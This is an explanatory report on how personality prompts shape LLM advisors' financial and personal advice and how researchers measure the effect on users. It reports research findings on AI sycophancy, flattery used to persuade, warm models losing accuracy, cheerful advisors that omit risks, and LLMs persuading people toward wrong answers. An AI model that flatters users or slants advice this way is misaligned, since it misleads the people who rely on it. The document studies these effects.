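# Personality Prompts and the Quality of Advice from Language Models

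## The Big Five traits and how a prompt assigns them to an advisor

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text in response to text. People now ask LLMs, especially ChatGPT, questions they once took to a bank, a teacher or a well-informed friend, such as where to invest, what to study or whether a symptom needs a doctor. A company that sets up an LLM advisor can easily give it a personality by writing a sentence or a paragraph that tells the model to be outgoing, careful or kind. The model then answers in that character. Researchers have only recently begun to study how this affects the advice. The instruction might change only the style of the answer, or it might also change the recommendation and therefore what the person decides. It might also have effects the developer didn't want, such as more factual errors.

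Researchers who study personality prompts usually describe personality with the Big Five, the standard scheme in academic psychology. The traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each is a scale, so a person is more or less extraverted rather than belonging to an extravert type. Psychologists measure the traits with questionnaires in which people rate how well statements such as "talks a lot" describe them. Some researchers score emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, instead.

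The adjectives in the table come from a 1992 list by the psychologists Robert McCrae and Oliver John. *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses this list to define the traits. The lines of advice are invented.

| Trait | People high in it tend to be | How it might show in an advisor's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | curious, imaginative, original | "I wonder whether you've ever looked at funds outside your own country." |
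| Conscientiousness | organized, reliable, thorough | "Add up your monthly costs first. Then set aside six months of them. Then invest." |
| Extraversion | assertive, enthusiastic, talkative | "Great, let's get our plan moving!" |
| Agreeableness | appreciative, forgiving, kind | "That's a thoughtful plan. Perhaps we could adjust one small thing?" |
| Neuroticism | anxious, tense, worrying | "I'd be afraid of the price dropping the week after you buy." |

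These lines follow patterns of word use found in *PersonaLLM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote personal stories in character. Extraverted characters used more positive words and more of "we" and "us". Neurotic ones used more words like "worry" and "afraid", and open ones more words like "wonder". Human essayists with the same traits showed the same patterns. Conscientious characters also wrote more about achievement, but conscientious human essayists did not, so a model's response to a trait word seems to be partly a stereotype of the trait.

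### System prompts and trait prompts

Before a conversation with a chat model begins, the developer provides a block of instructions called the system prompt, which users normally do not see and which stays in place for every reply. The model generates each answer as a continuation of the system prompt, the conversation so far and the newest question. A trait prompt is a passage, usually in the system prompt, that asks for a high, medium or low level of one or more Big Five traits. In an example from a slide presentation by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues on their work, the system prompt contains one sentence about an introverted, antagonistic, conscientious character. A separate user prompt, which does not mention personality, asks for an 800-word personal story.

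A trait prompt does not change the model's trained parameters, so a developer can change an advisor's character by editing a line of text. Training a model to be warm does change its parameters. Prompting is also the only practical choice for many researchers, because outsiders cannot alter the parameters of closed models. Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Vibe Check*, cite a review of papers from CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. Of the 153 papers that worked with LLMs between 2020 and 2024, 130 used closed models of the GPT family.

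The trait prompt is only one part of an advisor's system prompt. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) built a stock advisor on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and divided its system prompt into four layers. The recommendation layer contained a ranking of three stocks that the model had to defend as its own judgment. The task layer set the order of the arguments and limited the model to the figures in the company profiles. The style layer contained the trait prompt, and the context layer could add facts about the user, such as age, occupation and income. A developer also has to decide which part takes priority when two conflict. For a New York trip planner, Rahman and Desai gave the assigned personality top priority and the planning steps second priority.

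### Three ways of writing a trait prompt

The *PersonaLLM* prompt is a single sentence that begins "You are a character who is" and then lists five descriptors, one from each of these pairs: extroverted or introverted, agreeable or antagonistic, conscientious or unconscientious, neurotic or emotionally stable, open or closed to experience. There is no middle level, so the scheme allows 32 characters, and the researchers created each of them ten times per model. The prompt doesn't explain how an antagonistic character behaves, so the model has to rely on its training for that.

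In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) chose this method for two financial advisors because it is simple and, in their judgment, effective. Their "extroverted" advisor was also high in agreeableness and openness and low in conscientiousness and neuroticism. Their "conscientious" advisor was the reverse on all five traits, so differences between the two can't be attributed to extraversion alone.

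"Personality Prompting", or P2, a method from Jiang, Xu and colleagues, produces a longer prompt, most of which the model writes. The developer starts with the sentence "You are a/an X person", where X is the name of the trait, then replaces that name with several adjectives from psychological research. (For the low end of a trait, a model generates antonyms to use instead.) The developer then gives the adjectives to the model and asks for a short description of a person who fits them. This description is the trait prompt, and it goes before the situation and the question the model is to answer. The researchers expected several short sentences to steer a model better than one instruction. They borrowed the idea of working in steps from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

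The descriptions read as flattering. *SAC* (2025), which extends P2 from the Big Five to a sixteen-trait inventory, includes one for a trait called Complexity that begins "You have a complex and nuanced understanding of the world." A developer can read the description to see how the model interprets the trait, which the one-sentence prompt does not allow. But the wording depends on the model that wrote it. A model's description of an extravert might include a taste for risk that the developer never chose, which would matter in a financial advisor.

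Rahman and Desai's method, Trait Modulation Keys, leaves less to the model. For each trait at each level the developer inserts two passages:

- The Personality Key describes the character in adjectives, which for the low and high levels come from validated psychological word lists. For high agreeableness it begins "You are trustful, kind, considerate, and warm."
- The Style Cues Key spells out how such a character writes. For high agreeableness it has ten instructions. Among other things the model is to thank and praise the user where appropriate, put softeners such as "You might consider" before suggestions, prefer "could" and "might" to absolute statements, ask permission before correcting the user, and use a single exclamation mark for encouragement.

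Five traits at three levels make fifteen pairs of keys, and picking one level for each trait gives a developer 243 possible profiles. The medium level is new, and established word lists have no adjectives for people in the middle of a scale, so Rahman and Desai took the medium-level adjectives from research on the behaviour of people with average or flexible trait levels. They added the style cues because the personalities set by earlier prompts had shown up unevenly when the model did ordinary tasks, such as writing a blog post, rather than questionnaires.

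That solution makes the results harder to interpret. The stock advisor's high-extraversion prompt explicitly asks for exclamation marks, emojis and interjections. If the replies contain exclamation marks, the model has followed a formatting instruction, so the marks are weaker evidence of an extraverted character than they would be after a *PersonaLLM* prompt. The evidence is mixed on whether any of these prompts reliably produces the trait it names.

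### Tone and advice content

Suppose someone has $8,000 in savings, plans to buy a car in about two years, and asks an LLM advisor whether to put the money into shares of a fast-growing maker of medical devices. Here are two possible answers, invented for illustration rather than produced by a model.

An extraverted advisor might reply:

> What a great time to be asking! Medical devices are such an exciting field, and this company's sales grew 30% last year. I'd go for it! I'd put in $5,000 now and keep the rest for the car, and let's look at it again together in the spring!

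A conscientious advisor might reply:

> I would not put most of this money into one company. You need it in two years, and a single share can lose half its value in that time. First, I would work out what the car will cost. Second, I would keep that amount in an insured savings account. If money is left over, I would invest no more than $500 of it here, and only after checking the company's debts.

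The praise, exclamation marks and "let's" in one reply are tone, as are the level sentences and numbered steps in the other. Advice content is what the advisor recommends and which facts, risks and reasons it mentions. The two replies also differ in content. One recommends putting $5,000 into a single company's shares and mentions sales growth. The other recommends at most $500 and mentions the date of the car purchase, the possible loss and the company's debts.

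Tone and content can vary independently. An extraverted advisor could also have written, "Ooh, a new car! Let's keep that money safe in a savings account, because one share could lose half its value before you even get to the showroom!" Someone who followed this advice would end up with the same savings as someone who followed the dry version. A sober, orderly reply could also guide the reader step by step through the $5,000 purchase. So if users in an experiment prefer the extraverted advisor, researchers can't tell whether they liked its tone or its recommendation unless the experiment held one of them constant.

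Tone and content are not completely separate. An exclamation mark is tone and a sum of money is content, but hedging and length affect both. "The price might fall" and "the price will probably fall" give the reader different ideas of the risk, and a short reply has room for fewer warnings than a long one. The cues for high agreeableness discourage absolute statements and tell the advisor to ask permission before correcting someone. An advisor that follows them may never write "do not buy this", even when that is the right advice.

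Leakage can also start from the adjectives. Rahman and Desai meant their two keys to separate an agent's behaviour from the style of its language, and they told the trip planner to take its "behavioral decisions" from the Personality Key. That wording permits the personality to affect what the model proposes. The stock advisor's prompt is narrower. It asks for a character who is bold and assertive "in conversations", which gives the model little permission to make bold investments. The one-sentence *PersonaLLM* prompt doesn't limit the trait to conversation, so a model may apply "extroverted" to its conversation, its portfolio or both.

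### Personalities and financial advice in ChatGPT

ChatGPT users can choose its personality from a menu called "Base style and tone" in the personalization settings, according to OpenAI's help page. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* lists the choices as Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical, alongside four newer settings. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*, the newer settings let users ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headings and lists. They date from December 2025, and Komando (2026) was still explaining them to readers in October 2026 in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*. None of the options is named after a Big Five trait, though Friendly is close to high agreeableness.

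According to The Decoder, OpenAI says these settings affect tone and style but not the model's capabilities. The help page gives the example of a user who has selected Friendly, asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs, and gets ordinary working code without the friendly manner. Manner and substance are harder to separate in advice than in code because the same sentences carry both. Tom's Guide's *I changed ChatGPT's personality and it's 10x more useful now* describes Efficient as stripping away extra explanations and Cynical as questioning the user's assumptions. If those descriptions are right, both settings affect the content of advice. Efficient, for example, might omit the explanation of a loan's risk. OpenAI also says that a saved memory or custom instruction can override the selected personality if the two conflict.

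The same product now works with people's actual finances. OpenAI reported in *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money. It opened a preview of the finance feature to US Pro subscribers on May 15, 2026, and extended it to Plus subscribers on June 25. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, the feature is available to US users on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. They can connect bank and investment accounts and a credit report, then ask about spending, debts or how their portfolio is divided, on a dedicated page or in a regular ChatGPT conversation. ChatGPT cannot move money or make trades, and OpenAI states that it is not a registered investment adviser and that users are responsible for their own decisions.

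OpenAI tested the quality of the advice before the launch. It worked with more than 50 finance professionals on a benchmark of difficult personal finance tasks. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model at the time, scored 79 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. The announcement does not break these scores down by the personality a user has selected.

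## Three views of what an assigned personality does to advice

Research on LLM advisors with assigned personalities supports three different views of how the personality affects the advice. On the substance view, a personality changes what the advisor recommends and which facts it mentions. On the impressions view, a personality mainly changes what people think of the advisor, while their decisions depend on the reasons the advisor gives. On the fit view, the effect depends on the user and the task, so no personality is best for everyone. The labels are this report's, and several researchers have findings that support more than one view.

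### The substance view

This argument starts from the fact that language models learn to write from text by people. People who want to seem warm choose warmer words, but they also soften bad news, tell white lies and avoid contradicting each other. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, therefore expected warm wording and accommodating behaviour to occur together in training text, so that a model pushed toward the wording would pick up the behaviour too. They suggest human ratings as another possible cause, since developers train chat models partly on these ratings and raters may prefer a warm answer to a correct one.

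The next premise is that a model in character produces what the character would say, as well as how they would say it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out a general theory of this kind. On this theory, a model learns to imitate many sorts of people and fictional characters while it learns to predict text from a huge range of documents. Later training selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant, and evidence about one of the assistant's traits then changes its other traits. For example, models trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that a model trained on stories about human characters can show those characters' traits as an assistant, although the stories contain no direct evidence about the assistant. These are effects of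 training, but Marks and colleagues also cite work in which system prompts and training shifted the same internal representations of traits such as sycophancy. A prompt that assigns one trait might therefore bring in others that were not requested.

A character's outlook can greatly affect advice, because any advisor has to leave out most of the facts. If a company has rising sales and rising debts, a cheerful person will probably talk about the sales, and so will a model that imitates one. When Takayanagi and colleagues read their advisors' conversations, they found that the extroverted advisor dwelt on a stock's attractions and overlooked serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one was more balanced. A user who knows little about shares can't supply the missing facts and is unlikely to notice that they are missing. In that experiment, people were keener to use the extroverted advisor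 again even though they made worse choices with its help.

The weakest step in this argument is the one from training to prompting. Ibrahim and colleagues found smaller and less consistent losses of accuracy when they put their warmth instructions in a system prompt, and they do not claim that every way of making a model warm reduces its accuracy. The theory of Marks and colleagues also allows for exceptions. Training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in general, but not if the user explicitly asks for insecure code, because then the code is only evidence that the assistant follows instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. If a developer asks only for cheerful wording, the model may likewise change its wording without changing how it chooses facts.

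### The impressions view

A user of an LLM advisor judges both the advisor and the options. A warm manner is information about the advisor, not about whether a company has too much debt, so someone trying to choose well has little reason to give it weight. They do have reason to give weight to an argument that bears on their own situation.

Earlier research gives some reason to separate the two judgments. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it carried an AI label, yet relied on it just as much. They also cite Ruijten, who found that matching a system's style to the user's personality improved people's opinion of the system without making it more persuasive. But Ruijten also found that a system with a dominant style persuaded people more, even though they liked it less. That result is harder to reconcile with the impressions view,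 because dominance is a matter of manner.

The view's main support comes from two experiments on LLMs. Rahman and colleagues kept their stock advisor's ranking fixed and found that matching its style to the user's personality did not reliably change how users ranked the stocks, but fitting the same evidence to their circumstances and values did. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) gave charity chatbots eight different personalities. The personalities changed people's moods and how competent and risky they found the chatbots, but made no significant overall difference to donations. If the view is right, a developer can choose a personality for the user's comfort, as long as another part of the prompt fixes the recommendation and the evidence.

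Genç and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more, or thought it more competent, gave more money. They infer that personality affects decisions indirectly, through such perceptions, and do not conclude that it is harmless. If trust were the only factor, I'd expect pessimistic chatbots, which earned less trust, to collect less money, but they collected slightly more. The researchers suggest that the pessimism made people feel bad and that giving relieved the feeling, though they did not test this. If they are right, an advisor's manner can change a decision without improving either the reasons for it or the user's opinion of the advisor, which the impressions view does not allow for.

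### The fit view

The fit view draws on theories of "person-team fit" from research on human teams, which hold that teams do better when their members' personalities are compatible, either because the members are alike or because each supplies what the others lack. Advice through conversation is also partly joint work, since the user asks questions, raises objections and makes the decision. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) apply these theories to pairs of a person and an AI agent.

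A thorough advisor might help people who skip details but only slow down people who are already thorough. An experiment that averages over both groups could then find no effect, even though the advisor's personality affected everyone in it. A supporter of the fit view can therefore accept that the charity chatbots' personalities made no overall difference to donations, and ask whether they made a difference to particular kinds of donor.

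The simplest version of the view is that people do better with an advisor like themselves. Rahman and Desai review the evidence on whether people even prefer such an advisor, which is mixed. In an early experiment by Nass and Lee, extraverted users preferred an extraverted voice, and in another experiment, customers were more willing to buy when a service agent's extraversion matched their own. But Isbister and Nass found that people tended to favour a character whose personality complemented theirs, and Spagnolli and colleagues found no significant benefit from matching a health assistant's Big Five profile to the user's. Rahman and Desai attribute some of the inconsistency to experiments that treated a match as all or nothing, often on a single trait. In their own study, they measured closeness on all five traits at once, and users rated a trip planner higher when its profile was closer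 to their own.

Ju and Aral think the particular combination of personalities matters, and that similarity and difference are both too coarse. In their experiment, people made advertisements with an AI agent. Extraverted people did worst with a conscientious agent, but some other unlike pairs did well. The view is hard to refute and hard to use because, as they acknowledge, the good and bad pairings were not fully predictable beforehand. The Big Five alone give 25 combinations of one human trait with one AI trait. A developer might have to test them all, and test them again for each new model or task.

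The task itself also matters. Expressive, extraverted people tend to make a good first impression, but people planning trips in Rahman and Desai's study rated an advisor with moderate traits highest, and some found the highly expressive one insincere. Rahman and Desai recommend starting with a moderate personality and adjusting it to the user, in effect conceding that one personality may suit most people reasonably well for a given kind of task. They collected ratings, whereas Ju and Aral measured the quality of the finished work. A good fit could raise trust without improving the advice. Rahman and Desai call matching a "trust slider" for this reason, and say that designers may need to match less closely in areas such as health and finance.

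### Where the views are compatible

The substance view and the impressions view could both be right, since the first is mostly about what the model writes and the second is about what people do once the content is fixed. If people do base their decisions on the reasons they are given, a prompt that changes those reasons matters even more. A developer who lets a cheerful advisor pick the stock would then have the problem that Takayanagi and colleagues describe, but could largely avoid it by holding the stock and the evidence fixed.

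The fit between user and agent can also affect what the agent says. Ju and Aral analysed the chat logs for their three largest pairing effects, all harmful. In these pairings, the AI agent pushed back slightly less and took direction slightly more than an agent with a low level of the same trait. They suggest that this compliance may partly explain the worse advertisements. Ibrahim and colleagues worry about similar behaviour in warm models, but they expect it with users in general rather than only in certain pairings.

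The views still conflict on two points. The impressions view implies that manner has little effect on decisions when the content stays the same, and according to the fit view, a personality's average effect is not a good guide to its effect on a particular user.

### Five questions on which the views differ

The predictions below follow from the arguments above. The researchers did not all state them in this form.

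| Question | Substance view | Impressions view | Fit view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the prompt produce the named trait? | Yes, and related traits come with it | Yes, in wording that users notice | Yes, precisely enough to suit a particular user |
| Does the recommendation change? | Yes, unless the developer fixes it | Not much | It may, depending on the user and task |
| Do users decide differently when the recommendation is fixed? | Yes, if the advisor still chooses which facts to mention | Hardly at all, if the evidence is fixed too | Some do, perhaps in opposite directions |
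| Does matching help? | Not if the facts are still slanted | It may improve ratings, but not decisions | Yes, with the right pairing |
| What else changes? | Accuracy and willingness to contradict the user | Trust, liking and mood | Different things for different users |

All three views assume that the prompt works at least roughly as intended. The fit view depends on this most, because nobody can match a user with a trait that the advisor doesn't show. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) found that naming a trait had a clear effect for openness and neuroticism, but a weaker one for conscientiousness and agreeableness. If an experiment finds that an advisor prompted to be conscientious gives the same advice as any other, conscientiousness may make no difference, or the prompt may not have made the advisor very conscientious.

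Researchers can test whether the recommendation changes by asking a model the same question under several trait prompts and comparing the answers, which requires no users. If the model recommended the same stock every time, that would be evidence against the strong form of the substance view, but a weaker form could still be true if the model gave fewer warnings under the cheerful prompt.

An experiment that fixes the recommendation tests the impressions view fairly only if it also fixes the evidence. Otherwise a cheerful advisor could still change decisions by leaving out a company's debts, as the substance view predicts. Some research suggests that manner could matter even when both are fixed. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites research in which warm and competent chatbots obtained more donations, and other work in which warmth nudged uncertain people to accept an AI's answer. *The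 Decision to Verify* (2026) calls the findings on warmth mixed, but hypothesizes that a warm style makes users agree with a chatbot more and so rely on it too much. If that holds for identical answers, the impressions view is wrong about warmth, though it may still be right about other traits.

Matching is harder to test because "help" can mean higher ratings, better work or better decisions. In their stock-advisor experiment, Rahman and colleagues gave each user an advisor whose style matched the user's own personality. These matched styles did not reliably change decisions, which counts against the idea that similarity makes an advisor more persuasive. The result is much weaker evidence about Ju and Aral's version of the fit view, in which the best partner may be unlike the user. It also leaves open whether giving every user an advisor with the same strong personality would have changed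 their rankings.

The side effects of an assigned personality could matter as much as the advice itself. On the substance view, a warm advisor might agree with a user who is wrong about a medicine, even if its recommendations stayed sound on other subjects. On the impressions view, the concern is the user's feelings, such as the low mood that Genç and colleagues found after conversations with pessimistic chatbots. On the fit view, some users should be more exposed than others. Ibrahim and colleagues offer partial support for this, because their warm models lost the most accuracy when users said they were sad. But sadness is a passing state, and matching an advisor to a user's Big Five profile would not detect it.

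## How the effect of advice on users is measured

Suppose someone plans to save $100 a month, an LLM advisor recommends $150, and the person settles on $120. To find out whether the advice helped, researchers could ask what the person thought of the advisor (user ratings) or calculate how far the decision shifted toward the recommendation (movement toward the advisor). They could also compare the $120 with the amount a financial planner had already chosen for someone with the same income and bills (decision quality). Or they could ask two months later whether the person was still saving and could pay the rent.

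An advisor that does well on one of these outcomes often does poorly on another. For example, it can earn high ratings without changing anyone's decision, or change many decisions for the worse. Several recent experiments show this, though none of them varied the advisor's personality. A developer's claim that a friendly personality made an advisor "better" means little unless the developer says which outcome improved.

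### User ratings

Researchers usually give people a short questionnaire at the end of the conversation, asking them to rate how trustworthy, useful or likeable they found the advisor, often on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings are good evidence of what people thought of the experience and whether they would come back, but weaker evidence of how good their decisions were, because people tend to ask for advice on things they can't easily check.

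Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found a large difference in ratings and no clear difference in decisions. They entered people in a lottery for a real £97 prize and asked them to decide in advance how to split it between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some people first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant by text chat, and the rest decided alone. After exclusions, the sample was 572 people, including those who acted as advisors.

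People rated the LLM more trustworthy than the human advisors and its advice more convincing, both by about 0.9 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the LLM's average rating was higher than roughly four in five ratings of human advisors. Yet people gave an average of £25.8 after talking to the LLM, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 without advice, and these differences were not statistically significant.

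This may be because the LLM and the human advisors recommended similar amounts. In the chat logs, when advisors named an amount, the LLM's suggestions averaged £36.7 and the humans' averaged £35.9. People who received almost the same recommendation made almost the same decision, whatever they thought of the advisor, which is roughly what the impressions view predicts. But the experiment is not a clean test of that view, because the LLM wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisors and gave more facts and reasons, so the evidence differed as well as the manner. Each average is also uncertain by about £4 in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

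Users can give good ratings to advice that affects them badly. Stanford University (2026) describes a study in *Science* of chatbots that gave overly agreeable advice on interpersonal dilemmas. The advice left users more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, but they still preferred the agreeable chatbot.

Ratings also change as people get used to an advisor. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had no information about its users, another's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile based on a long survey. With each session, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and rated it more competent and more useful. Neither form of personalisation made these ratings rise faster.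 An experimenter who compared a personalised chatbot on day five with an ordinary one on day one would have mistaken an effect of familiarity for one of personalisation. A single session also can't show whether a personality that makes a strong first impression loses its advantage within a week.

The same study measured "advice uptake" with another rating, in which participants used a seven-point scale to show how much they agreed with the statement "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today." The study did not check whether they later acted on the advice. After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot agreed less than the others, by 0.34 points in the summary group and 0.39 in the survey group.

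People's reports of their own behaviour can also be wrong. The three groups described their conversations as equally intimate in questionnaires, but when Akbulut and colleagues counted the pieces of personal information in the messages, the number rose fastest among people whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions.

Some researchers ask outsiders, rather than the recipient, to judge the advice. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, took 50 requests for help with self-discipline from Reddit and showed the replies to people experienced in giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches. The raters did not know who or what had written each reply. They preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. Outsiders have less reason than the recipient to enjoy flattery, and they can compare many replies to one problem. But they can only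 guess what the recipient would have done with the advice.

### Movement toward the advisor

Psychologists were measuring how far people move toward advice long before LLMs existed. In a typical experiment, a person estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an advisor's estimate and may revise their own. The experimenter then calculates the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

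For the saver who went from $100 to $120 after a recommendation of $150, the score is (120 − 100) / (150 − 100) = 0.4, meaning the saver moved 40% of the way to the recommendation. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1. A saver who reacted against the advice and cut the plan to $90 would score −0.2.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the experimenters' description of the advisor suggested low-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Moving halfway is usually best if the person's and the advisor's estimates are about equally good and their errors are independent, so people generally give advice too little weight. When the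 advice is bad, however, moving halfway gives it too much weight.

The weight of advice doesn't measure whether the advice was right. If the financial planner's figure was $130, the saver's estimate went from $30 off to $10 off. If the planner's figure was $90, the estimate went from $10 off to $30 off. The weight of advice is 0.4 in both cases, even though the advice improved the estimate in the first and made it worse in the second.

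The weight of advice formula also cannot give a score when the advisor recommends what the person already planned, because the denominator is then zero. This is a serious gap for research on personality, since a very agreeable advisor may often endorse the user's plan, and the user may then hold to a bad plan more firmly. To detect that effect, experimenters also need to ask how confident people are before and after the conversation.

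Averaging the scores can also hide how a person uses advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) points out that a mean score of 0.3 can come from someone who always moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or from someone who ignores 70% of the recommendations and fully adopts the rest. The second person might be sensibly picking out the good advice. In an earlier study cited in the paper, Soll and Larrick found that scores clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1, so the mean described few of the actual decisions. Love and colleagues recommend plotting all the scores.

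Two papers could also report very different weights for the same behaviour because they average differently. Suppose one user starts $10 away from the advice and adopts it fully, for a weight of 1, while another starts $100 away and moves $20 towards it, for a weight of 0.2. The mean of the two weights is 0.6. A single weight estimated for both users by least squares is (10 × 10 + 100 × 20) / (10² + 100²), or about 0.21, because the user with the larger gap counts for far more. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, includes both kinds of estimate and notes this difference.

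Many decisions involve choosing between options or ranking them rather than estimating a number. For choices, researchers can calculate a "switch fraction", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines as how often people switch from their initial answer to the advisor's. For rankings, they can use a distance between lists such as the footrule, which adds up how many places each item has moved.

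### Advice that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people will shift their views a long way toward those of an advisor that has never been right. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an LLM, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. The researchers told the LLM which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it always defended the right answer for some participants and always the wrong answer for others. Some of the experiments included a third group, whose assistant was right half the time.

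In one experiment, 128 students never learned whether their answers were correct. In the fifth conversation, each student's LLM assistant disagreed with them about a question they had been unsure about. It persuaded 90% of the students whose assistant had always been right and 89% of those whose assistant had always been wrong. On a seven-point scale of how often the assistant was wrong, students rated the reliable assistant 3.0 and the unreliable one 4.0. Their ratings therefore reflected the difference in quality, but their decisions did not.

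Another experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion harder. In the final conversation, the LLM argued against the correct answer that each student was most confident in (95% on average). Among students who hadn't been told the correct answers along the way, 48% gave in to an assistant that had always been wrong until then and 38% to one that had always been right, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, 21% gave in to the unreliable assistant and 67% to the reliable one, so a good record made it easier for the LLM to mislead students the one time it was wrong. Few people who use an LLM for financial or medical advice find out so quickly whether the advice was right.

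Confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy. In the first experiment, with 123 students who did get feedback, average confidence on the final question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The design partly explains why accuracy didn't improve. The LLM always took the opposite side and was right about half the time, so accuracy would have been about 50% even if it had persuaded everyone. Still, a researcher who recorded only confidence or movement would have concluded that the conversations were very successful.

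Among LLM conversations in which the participant started out disagreeing, the odds of success were about 2.5 times as high when the LLM's opening message contained flattery. Jones and colleagues controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation, but they did not randomly assign flattery, so the LLM may have flattered people who already seemed willing to change their minds. If flattery did raise the odds, that would matter for trait prompts, because Rahman and Desai's cues for high agreeableness include instructions to praise the user.

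The last experiment compared GPT-5 with human persuaders. Across all conversations, GPT-5 won agreement 83% of the time and the humans 65%. Maier and colleagues found no such advantage over human advisors when people decided how much to donate. Differences between the two tasks could explain the different results. Jones and colleagues told both the LLM and the humans to persuade, and their questions had correct answers, so a fluent explanation of physics could settle them. The advisors in the donation experiment had no side to defend, and the choice depended on what each person valued.

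### Decision quality

To measure decision quality, researchers need a standard set before they see the decisions. For a physics question, the standard is the correct answer, while for advice on investments or health it is usually an expert's judgment about the particular case. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large study in which chatbots were less helpful than search engines to members of the public making medical decisions. Testing the model alone could not have shown this, because users also have to describe their symptoms, understand the answer and decide what to do.

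When the decision is a ranking, a common measure is Spearman's rho, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Takayanagi and colleagues used it to compare people's rankings of stocks with an expert's. To calculate it, take the difference between the two ranks of each item, square the differences and add them up. The general formula for n items without ties is

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

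With four items, n × (n² − 1) is 60, so the formula becomes rho = 1 − (sum of squared rank differences)/10. Here are some scores for people whose rankings the researcher compares with an expert's order of A, B, C, D:

| Person's ranking | Rank differences for A, B, C, D | Sum of squares | rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C, D | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| A, B, D, C | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
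| B, C, D, A | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | −0.2 |
| D, C, B, A | 3, 1, 1, 3 | 20 | −1 |

Swapping two adjacent stocks lowers rho by 0.2 wherever they are in the list, even though someone who plans to buy only their top choice is worse off only when the best two are swapped.

With only four items to rank, luck plays a large part. Four of the 24 possible orderings score 0.8 or better, so a person who ranks at random has a one in six chance of looking nearly expert. Random rankings have a mean rho of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√3, or about 0.58. If 30 people rank at random, the standard error of their mean score is 0.58/√30, or about 0.11, so the group could easily average anything from −0.2 to 0.2.

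The uncertainty is greater when researchers compare two groups. For two separate groups of 30, the standard error of the difference is about 0.15, so one advisor's users would have to average about 0.3 higher than the other's before chance became an unlikely explanation. That difference is equivalent to one and a half swaps of adjacent items per person. These figures are only a rough guide, because rankings by people who know something about the subject may vary less than random ones. Longer lists reduce the uncertainty. With ten items, the standard deviation for random rankings falls to 0.33.

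A high rho is also only as meaningful as the expert's ranking. Experts can disagree, and a standard based on later share prices would reward lucky choices. Some decisions have no standard for judging the choice, such as how much of a £97 prize a person should donate. Maier and colleagues could therefore measure whether advice changed donations but not whether it improved them.

### The user's life weeks later

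Few researchers follow users for long enough to find out whether things go better after they get advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did so in a trial for the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They randomly assigned each person in a representative UK sample of 2,302 to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight versions, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These eight differed in how much the prompt stressed safety, whether it asked for actionable advice, and whether the model had personal information about the user. In the ninth, people talked about their hobbies. The researchers questioned participants before and after the conversation and again two to three weeks later, when about 95% took part.

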